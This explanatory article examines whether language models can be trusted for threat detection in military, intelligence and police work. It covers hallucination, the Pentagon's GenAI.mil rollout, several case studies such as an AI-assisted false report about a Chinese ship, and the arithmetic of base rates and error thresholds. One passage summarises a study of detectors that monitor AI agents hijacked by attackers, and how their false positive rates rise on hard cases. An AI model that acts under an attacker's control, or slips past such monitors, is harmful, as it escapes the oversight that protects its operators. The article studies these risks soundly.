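# Whether to trust language models with threat detection in security decisions

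## Language models in threat detection and intelligence work

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. It can answer questions, summarise documents and call tools such as a search engine. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are familiar products of this kind. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and network defence teams now use language models, or plan to, for threat detection, which means deciding whether a person, object, message or event signals intended harm. Much of the material they assess is text, far more than any staff can read, and a model can read it quickly. But models sometimes present false statements as fact, and these read as fluently as the true ones.

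### How a language model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts from all the text so far: the operator's instructions, the question, any documents that the user has pasted in or a search has fetched. From that text it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

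P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Nothing in that product refers to the world outside the text. Training makes a true continuation likely when the training data contained the fact often and consistently. Developers then train the model further on rated or checked answers, which makes useful replies more likely. But no step checks whether a sentence is true unless someone adds one.

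When an analyst gives a model an account of a meeting and asks when it began, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the correct hour if the account states it. If the account doesn't, the model may reply that no time is given, or it may begin with "the meeting began at" and then have to supply a plausible hour. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute write in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) that models that predict sequences can generate plausible statements with no grounding in reality. This is usually called hallucination. Models have become far more capable since 2024, but they still build their answers token by token.

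One common remedy for hallucination is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, relies on retrieval in its own AI platform. The launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), claims that retrieval and Google Search together dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination, but gives no figure. Retrieval is sound in principle because it gives the model the right fact to copy, but the search can still fetch the wrong document, and the model can still misstate what the right one says.

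A classifier is a different, older kind of tool. Its developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, such as malicious and harmless emails. It then gives each new email a score and flags those that score above a threshold set by the operator. A lower threshold catches more of the malicious emails but also flags more of the harmless ones. A classifier can mislabel an email, but it can only choose from a fixed set of labels, so it cannot make up a sender's name or a motive. A language model can do the same job if someone asks it for one word, "threat" or "harmless". People usually ask for more, such as who, where and why, and each further sentence can contain another error.

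### From raw information to a decision

In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service that can go where they cannot to observe and interpret for them. Martin's examples of collection are case officers who recruit sources, satellites that photograph missile sites, and intercepts of people plotting attacks. Collection is followed by reading, assessment, a report and, sometimes, action.

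Most current uses of language models are in the reading stage. Analysts start the day by sorting new material into items that support what they already think, items that change it, and items that are merely interesting. SCSP proposes using models to summarise and translate this material, extract names and the links between them, and detect sudden rises in reporting on one subject. Models can also answer questions from an agency's own holdings. In June 2026 the Department of War (2026) moved the contents of GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents, into its general AI platform. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon data official, told an industry conference in October that the platform should help staff find things in repositories they could not effectively use before.

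The intelligence practitioners whom SCSP consulted did not want a system that showed them only the most relevant items, because analysts build their expertise by reading the less relevant ones too. An analyst who has read only summaries for two years may be worse at judging whether a summary is right.

At the assessment stage, the analyst decides what the material means. Models can list competing explanations or sketch scenarios. SCSP argues that these suggestions only have to be plausible, since the analyst will test them. The finished judgement has to meet a higher standard. American directives require analysts to describe their sources in detail and state how much confidence they place in them, which is hard to do with a system whose path from evidence to conclusion nobody can fully inspect.

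Models already draft intelligence reports. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had produced its first report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Usually, other offices that know the subject review a draft, and then editors and managers do, before a customer sees it. These checks can fail. Earlier in 2026, American forces set out to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report that someone had written with a chatbot's help, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, which draws on CNN's reporting.

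Some in the profession want to abandon the sequence. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a framework in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt to one another. This would be faster, but it would presumably also give people fewer chances to stop a false statement before somebody acts on it.

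Network defence goes through the same stages in minutes. Sensors on a computer network raise many automatic alerts. In alert triage, the first sorting, an analyst or a program closes each alert or passes it on for investigation. The US Army's cyber command has been building AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps with software tools) for this kind of work since April 2026, including some for network analysis. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that people still check all of the agents' work and that the command gives an agent more freedom as its performance allows, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The Army was also about to make the first awards in Project Griffin, which aims to develop agents that detect malicious activity and respond to it autonomously.

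The same model's output can lead to consequences more or less directly, depending on the model's permitted use. The permitted use is what the output may cause: it may inform a search, flag a case, close a case, or trigger action. Closing a case is more serious than it sounds, because nobody looks again at a case that was wrongly closed, whereas a person does look at one that was wrongly flagged.

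### GenAI.mil and the push to adopt

SCSP found in 2024 that managers in the American and Australian intelligence services had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. It called their worries about the technology's limits well-founded at the time, but urged them to move faster. Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was also using AI by then, but does not describe the tasks.

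American policy has since moved sharply in the other direction. On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. It launched with Google's Gemini and was cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth that sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". GenAI.mil is one of them and is meant to give three million people access to leading models at all classification levels. Other projects are closer to the use of force. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it), and Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours.

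Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model does what its users intend. He wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. Officials are to track speed of deployment, usage and mission impact, and funding will depend largely on usage and mission impact. None of these metrics is an error rate; the closest he comes is ordering benchmarks for "model objectivity", in a passage mainly about ideological tuning.

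In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded its use of AI beyond unclassified work. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, that will deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The reported user numbers are large but a little unreliable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed on 12 June that 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). Later that month, the Department of War said that 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at all over six months, so the daily figure is hard to take literally. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August, when it had 1.7 million users, and by late September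 more than two million people had used it in a single week, according to Graham (2026).

Perhaps very little of this use is threat detection. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's side of the work, who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and concerns routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The totals show how many people could ask a model about a threat, but they don't measure how well it answers such questions.

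Similarly, the CIA plans to put AI assistants in all its analysis platforms, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The assistants will draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, while humans will still make the important decisions. The article also reports that the agency tested 300 AI projects in a year, on tasks such as data processing and translation. Public examples from civilian security are scarcer. One is an agent that drafts spot reports, which are short accounts of an event in progress, for the White House task force on the 2026 football World Cup. A Pentagon team built it with personnel from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military.

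### The case for adoption

The best argument for using language models starts from the errors that analysts already make. Analysts typically base a report on a few strong pieces of evidence that they have found and weighed by hand, and SCSP points out that this makes them more likely to miss a crucial item, perhaps one that contradicts their conclusion. They also grow attached to their established views. A model can go through far more of the material and may be less likely to favor evidence that fits the existing view. An agency that refuses the tool will still miss threats, so on this argument the fair comparison is with how its current staff ordinarily perform. SCSP admits that a model may report a pattern that no analyst can verify. It suggests treating the model like a human informant, by judging it on its record and corroborating what it reports, which seems right but requires someone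 to keep that record.

Supporters also point to speed. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, said that the World Cup agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, and that another agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Hetrick's team built the tools, and his figures measure only time. If properly checking a report produced in 90 seconds takes 15 minutes, most of the saving is lost, while skipping the check risks missing errors.

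The argument officials press hardest is that America must keep up with its adversaries. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in October that hostile actors may use the technology whatever rules America adopts, so its defenders must have it and stay ahead. Ellis makes the same case about China. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice. These are good reasons to own the technology and learn to use it, but China's use of language models doesn't settle which tasks to give them or provide a reason to believe what a model writes in a particular case.

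### The terms for error

Whether to give a model a particular task depends on how often it errs and whether it tends to miss threats or raise false alarms. The standard terms for these errors are easiest to learn from counts. In an invented example, a system reviews 1,000 cases, 100 of them real threats, and flags 125.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
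| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are misses, or false negatives, so the miss rate is 20%. The 45 harmless cases that the system flags are false positives, and the false positive rate is their share of all harmless cases, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 125, or 64%. The other 36% of flags here are wrong, although people often take a 5% false positive rate to mean that only 5% of flags are wrong.

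Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the system labeled each of its 125 flags "80% likely". If it were well calibrated, 100 of them would be real threats. Only 80 are, so it is overconfident. The other 45 flags would be confident errors, which are wrong answers given with a high stated probability or no sign of doubt. The table has no row for abstention, where a model gives no answer because it does not know. Anyone who tests a model that can abstain has to decide how to count those cases.

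Such a table also omits hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. For example, one of the 80 correct flags might come with a summary that names the wrong man.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer who approves all 125 flags approves the 45 that are wrong, and one who sees only the flags never sees the 20 threats that the system missed. Language models may make this tendency worse. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that the models' assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

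## The false report on a Chinese ship and other failures in use

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report sent American forces after a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Almost everything public about the episode comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, by Lillis and Cohen (2026), which CNN published on 18 September. Other outlets have retold the article, and their versions differ on a few important details.

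### From a cargo list to a boarding party

An analyst at US Special Operations Command wrote the report. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. Asking a model about a document is an ordinary use at the reading stage, and the usual check is to compare the answer with the document. No account establishes whether the analyst skipped this check or the check failed.

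The chatbot had the manifest and other real documents to work from, but it wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. News reports differ on who gathered the other material. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot itself combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from the government's holdings. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied the secret and open material. If the chatbot gathered it, the analyst may never have read the intercepts, whereas an analyst who supplied them had them to hand.

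At this point, no one traced the claim to a particular source. When one answer combines a manifest, intercepts and public material, a reader can't tell which of them supports the words "nuclear weapons", or whether any of them does.

One of CNN's sources called the error a hallucination, but "misidentified the cargo" could mean several things. The chatbot may have named goods that weren't in the manifest, garbled an entry, or read the entry correctly but wrongly inferred what the goods were for. Many industrial products, such as vacuum pumps, have both civilian and nuclear uses. Comparing the answer with the manifest exposes the first two errors, but catching a bad inference takes someone who knows how weapons programmes buy their equipment, and none of the accounts mentions such a specialist.

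The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This added no evidence, but the format made the claim more believable. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. The officials who eventually examined the report had to discover the chatbot's part in it, which suggests that no label disclosed it. A label might have prompted someone to ask for the evidence sooner.

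The report then circulated across the military. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, nobody has disclosed which of the usual reviews, if any, the report went through first. The officers who received it may well have assumed that someone had already checked it.

Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air. The planners had apparently reached this stage without checking the underlying intelligence.

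Officials took a closer look only shortly before the operation was due to begin. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) adds that they reviewed the original data and found inconsistencies in how the report identified the cargo. If that is right, the evidence against the claim had been available from the start, and before writing anything, the analyst could have made the check that stopped the operation.

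When the analyst typed the question, the permitted use of the answer may have been only to inform a search. A few steps later the answer was triggering action, apparently without anyone having decided that it should.

### What is still unknown about the ship

All of CNN's sources are unnamed. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told its reporters that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The New Republic notes that it is unclear whether the tool was GenAI.mil. The ship's name and the exact date are not public. One of the sources said that the report "almost started a war", but Perfil reasonably objects that the public evidence is too thin to judge whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

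The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Within two days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They asked for inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs) to have unrestricted access to the case, to the Minab strike discussed below, and to any similar incidents not yet public, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). The letter rests on press reports. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Neither Hegseth nor Clayton seems to have answered in public since.

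Still, CNN's account is detailed, several people support its central facts, and the sequence of events it describes is quite ordinary. Some of the older intelligence officials CNN interviewed, including some who broadly favour AI, said it has put analysts under pressure to produce and distribute intelligence faster. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that several sources also said younger analysts, who are used to chatbots, are more likely to trust them without enough questioning. These are impressions, and experiments on automation bias give better evidence about who over-trusts a machine and when. But the pressure for speed fits this case, since an analyst with more time might have checked the manifest again.

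### A football match that never took place

British police had made a smaller mistake of the same sort some months earlier. On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League without any of the Israeli club's supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had classed the match as high risk and had sent a report to the city's Safety Advisory Group, which considered whether to keep the visiting fans out. The report listed, among earlier fixtures, a match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place.

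PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* reports three explanations that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave Members of Parliament. On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping" for the nonexistent match and, when an MP asked whether the force had simply done an AI search, replied, "No, not at all." On 6 January he said officers had found the match through Google and added, "We do not use AI." Later that month he wrote to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that it had come from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models. He wrote that he had learned this only the previous Friday and had honestly believed his earlier answers, according to The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*.

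At the January hearing, Guildford said that officers had gone searching because they could not find what they wanted in the normal system, which holds intelligence reports on previous games. If so, before they asked Copilot the police already had good evidence that the match had not taken place, but they treated the missing record as a gap to fill. A language model is a poor tool for filling such a gap because it may invent a fixture. West Ham's published results would have shown within a minute whether the match took place.

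The force also took more than five weeks after MPs first raised the match to work out which tool had produced it, presumably because nobody had recorded where each statement in the report came from. Leaving this unrecorded is itself a failure, because a force that misidentifies the source of an error will correct the wrong procedure.

It is harder to say how much the false match contributed to the ban. Guildford called it one element in a document of eight or nine pages and stood by the rest. The force's main argument concerned violence around Maccabi's 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam, and Dutch police dispute what the report said about that too. PC Gamer's headline that the decision "was based on AI making stuff up" therefore overstates Copilot's role. The report apparently had serious weaknesses besides Copilot's error, and the ban might have been imposed even if the report had left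 out the West Ham match.

Guildford stepped down in January. On 26 August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member, and had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The investigation will cover the false match, among other matters, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* (2026).

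### The account that OpenAI did not report

The errors in the ship and Birmingham cases exaggerated the danger. In Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, the danger was real, but the company that had noticed it did not tell the police.

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot, and OpenAI's automated review system flagged the posts. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call them. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) lists the victims as the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator.

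OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only where there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company says it saw no credible or imminent planning. It explained in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) that it set the bar so high because police who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and the family, and because referrals raise privacy concerns.

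The system flagged the right person, but the people who reviewed the case closed it. The failure was neither a hallucination nor a result of reviewers trusting a machine too much. The accounts don't describe the system, so it may not have been a language model.

The reviewers may even have followed their rule correctly, since the attack came more than seven months after the flag and was hard to call imminent at that point. If they did, the fault lay in the rule, and more careful reviewers would have reached the same result, because a rule that required imminence excluded people who talk about violence long before they commit it.

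The police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. OpenAI knew about the gun scenarios but apparently not about these visits, and the police apparently did not know about the scenarios. A referral from OpenAI would have given the police both pieces of information, although nobody can say whether they would have acted on the referral.

The attacker also evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had announced the attacker's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote to Canada's AI minister promising better detection of users who evade bans, stronger protocols for contacting the police, and a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement. By July the provincial government was planning legal action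 over the failure to notify the police, according to Strickland's *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In September the federal government spoke of "serious questions" after an American journalist revealed some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT.

Whether OpenAI should report every such user depends partly on how many users it flags for violent content in a year, and none of the accounts gives that number. People also describe gun violence to a chatbot because they are writing a thriller or because they are upset. The police could look into every flagged user if there were fifty, but with fifty thousand, a lower threshold for reporting would send officers to the homes of many harmless people and might lead them to overlook the one report that mattered.

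### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said it killed 150 students, and the Iranian Red Crescent gave a total of 175 dead. Reuters has not confirmed either figure. An internal American investigation found early on that US forces were probably responsible.

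The senators' letter cites the bombing of a girls' school in Minab alongside the ship report, and refers to "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data". Reporting so far emphasizes the outdated data much more than the AI. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, in The Straits Times, cites two sources who said the officials who built the targeting packages appear to have used out-of-date intelligence. A wall painted with murals separated the school from a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), a Reuters report in TimesLIVE, shows that the school was not hard to identify. It had a website with photographs of the children, an entry in a local business listing, and playground markings visible in satellite images. CNN later reported that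 the American command had ignored a warning that its intelligence was badly out of date.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military used AI to help select targets in the campaign and missed a note that one of the targets was a school. But even a system that never made anything up would have repeated the old database entry, and testers who compared its output with the database would not have caught the error. The remedies are a date on every entry, someone responsible for keeping it current, and a look at recent imagery before a strike. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that the lesson was to review target lists periodically and more closely.

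Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told the LA Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. That suggests a shortage of skilled reviewers, which would have been dangerous with or without AI. The AI may still have made things worse, since software that proposes thousands of targets leaves less time to examine each one. No public evidence shows whether it did. Four months after the strike, Frankel reported in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) that there was still no full account of it.

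Minab is therefore weak evidence about language models themselves, but it is a useful warning about retrieval, because a model that draws on a neglected database will repeat any outdated information in it.

### Why cases give no error rate

Cases like these are good evidence of how an error spreads, which an average would not reveal. The claim about the ship became more credible as it moved away from the evidence, because each person who handled it saw a more finished document and less of what lay behind it. This one case is also enough to disprove any assurance that review within the American military always stops a chatbot's false report before forces start to move. A manager can also go through the episode step by step and ask where their own agency's procedures would have caught the mistake.

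Individual cases can't establish an error rate. Suppose the ship report was the only false one to reach operational planners that spring. The rate would be 0.1% if analysts wrote 1,000 reports with AI in those months, and 0.001% if they wrote 100,000. Neither the actual number of reports nor the number of errors is public. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations of this kind had not been isolated incidents in the intelligence community, but the remark came without a count.

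The known cases are also unrepresentative, because errors become public when people die, politicians quarrel over them, or somebody talks to a reporter. The public knows about the flagged ChatGPT account, for example, only because its owner went on to kill eight people. Nobody reports the error when an analyst deletes a false sentence from a summary, or when a model wrongly dismisses a warning and nothing happens for a year. Such missed warnings are probably the most under-reported errors.

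Analysts without chatbots also write false reports, but nobody has published how many they wrote in the same months, so the cases can't be compared with unaided work. In hindsight, each skipped check seems obvious, but running it on thousands of correct reports would have taken time that the cases don't record.

The organisations that use these systems could count errors themselves, but it isn't clear that they will. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). For now, anyone who needs an error rate will have to decide how high a rate is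 acceptable for the intended use, then test the model to measure its actual rate.

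## How low the error rate must be

The acceptable error rate for a model depends on what its output can lead to, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and, more than most people expect, how rare real threats are among the cases it reads. An official can work out the required rate from these facts, and should do so before anyone tests a model, because people who already know a model's score are tempted to call it good enough.

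### The error that matters in each permitted use

When a model is used only to guide a search, a miss usually does more harm than a false lead. An analyst can rule out a false lead in a few minutes by opening the document, but a document that the model leaves out may never be read. Fairly high error rates are therefore acceptable in this use, as long as somebody does open the document. West Midlands Police put a search result straight into a report, which then presented an invented football match as fact.

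When a model flags cases for people to examine, false alarms are usually the main constraint, because each one takes reviewers' time. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, judges detection systems by the share of attacks they find while raising at most ten false positives a day. In Canale's simulated company network, simple pattern-matching rules caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they caught 1%. Missed threats matter less in this use, provided the unflagged cases still get as much attention as they did before. If managers stop looking at those cases, the model is in effect closing them, even if it is officially permitted only to flag cases.

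When a model closes cases, the main concern is missed threats, which a high accuracy figure can hide. Among 1,000,000 cases with 100 real threats, a program that closed every case unread would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every threat. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes the same point about alarms. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm nearly always means there is no intrusion, however few intrusions the detector catches. An official should instead ask what share of the real threats the model closed.

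When the output triggers action, false alarms usually matter most, as they did when American forces set out to intercept the Chinese ship. Low-harm, reversible actions are an exception. Suspending an innocent employee's login for ten minutes is annoying, but an intruder left logged in for that long could copy a lot of files.

### Turning costs into a threshold

A simple rule settles how sure anyone must be before acting. Suppose that a case has probability p of being a real threat. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. The expected costs of the two choices are:

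Acting: (1 − p) × C_FP

Not acting: p × C_FN

Acting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, staff should act on anything with more than a 10% chance of being a threat. If the harms are reversed, they should act only when the chance is above 90%.

Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can therefore be right to act on a case that is probably harmless, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng (2008) give a security example in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, where searching an innocent passenger does far less harm than letting a terrorist carry a bomb onto a flight. Arresting a passenger needs a different threshold from searching one, even when the evidence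 is the same.

The costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan shows that a widely used set of bank loan data came with contradictory costs because its compilers had measured some of them against different baselines. In security work, this mistake is likely to involve the investigator's time. Suppose an investigation takes one day whether or not the threat is real, and an undetected threat does damage worth ten days. A false alarm wastes one day. A miss loses nine more days than catching the threat would, because catching it also takes a day. The correct costs are therefore 1 and 9, which give the 10% threshold, rather than 1 and 10.

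The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a price on a life, but someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American study of lie detectors in security screening, argues that such trade-offs are value judgements best left to elected officials or the people they designate. Engineers often make them anyway. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a test of Amazon Web Services' agent for investigating security alerts, weights detection nine times as heavily as the rejection of false alarms, on the grounds that a missed attacker keeps access to the system while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. The weight is part of a summary score, so it doesn't strictly mean that one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, but it expresses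 a similar judgement, which an agency would adopt along with the score.

The rule needs an accurate probability, and a model's "80% likely" may not be accurate. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative in which testers try many thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. This works even with badly calibrated scores, as long as real threats tend to score higher than harmless cases.

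### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Precision, the share of flags that are right, is also the probability that a flagged case is a real threat. Bayes' rule gives it from the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real threats and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless but get flagged.

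If 100 of 1,000,000 cases are real threats (a base rate of 0.01%), a model with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 99 of the threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless cases. Precision is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%. A reviewer will find about one real threat in every hundred flags, even though both of the model's rates sound excellent.

The false positive rate has to fall to fix this, because the model already finds all but one of the threats. To reach 50% precision, it could wrongly flag only 99 of the 999,900 harmless cases. That is a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of its current rate.

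The cost rule says what precision a use needs. If staff act on every flag, acting beats ignoring the flags only when precision is above the cost threshold. Putting the two formulas together gives the highest false positive rate that the use can bear:

highest f = r × b / (1 − b) × C_FN / C_FP

For the same million cases and 99% recall, the results are:

| Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Precision needed | False flags allowed | Highest false positive rate |
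|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 891 | 0.089% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 99 | 0.0099% |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 11 | 0.0011% |

Even in the most forgiving row, a model with a 1% false positive rate raises about eleven times too many false alarms.

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection, starting with a medical test with the same rates and admitting surprise at the 1% answer. Axelsson then considered a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real, so recall makes little difference to that share. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach a false positive rate that low, and expected security officers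 who received mostly false alarms to quickly learn to ignore all of them.

Axelsson had to guess how common intrusions were, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a real security operations centre, which received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were for true attacks, the same base rate as in the example above. Another 27% were for attack attempts that failed, and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason. If failed attempts count as threats, the base rate rises to about 27%, and a model with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 97% precision instead of 1%. An agency should therefore write down what counts as a threat before it agrees to any error rate. Otherwise, a supplier can pick the definition that makes its product look best.

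Screening people has the same problem, with worse consequences for those wrongly flagged. The National Research Council considered testing 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, with a lie detector more accurate than it expected any to be in the field. If set to catch 16 of the 20, the detector would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), tests with few false alarms will not catch most major violators and will still flag some truthful people.

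The false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that watch for AI agents under an attacker's control. One of them, set to catch 80% of attacks, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that the testers chose because they were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of all runs were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with the ordinary runs and 3.9% with the hard ones. A supplier who tests on easy harmless cases can therefore honestly report a much lower false positive rate than the customer will see.

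It is often best to use the model later, after other evidence has narrowed the list of suspects. The National Research Council calculated that when a test catches half of all liars, about 81% of the people it flags are lying if half of those tested are, but only about 0.4% are if one in 1,000 is. A model that would be useless for screening every employee's email might therefore be quite useful for checking the mailboxes of the twelve people who had access to a leaked file.

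### Errors in a report add up

A flag is a single judgement, but an intelligence report may contain dozens of claims. If a report has 20 claims, each is 98% reliable, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Even if 98% of a model's claims are accurate, about a third of such reports will contain at least one false claim. For 95% of the reports to be free of errors, each claim would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

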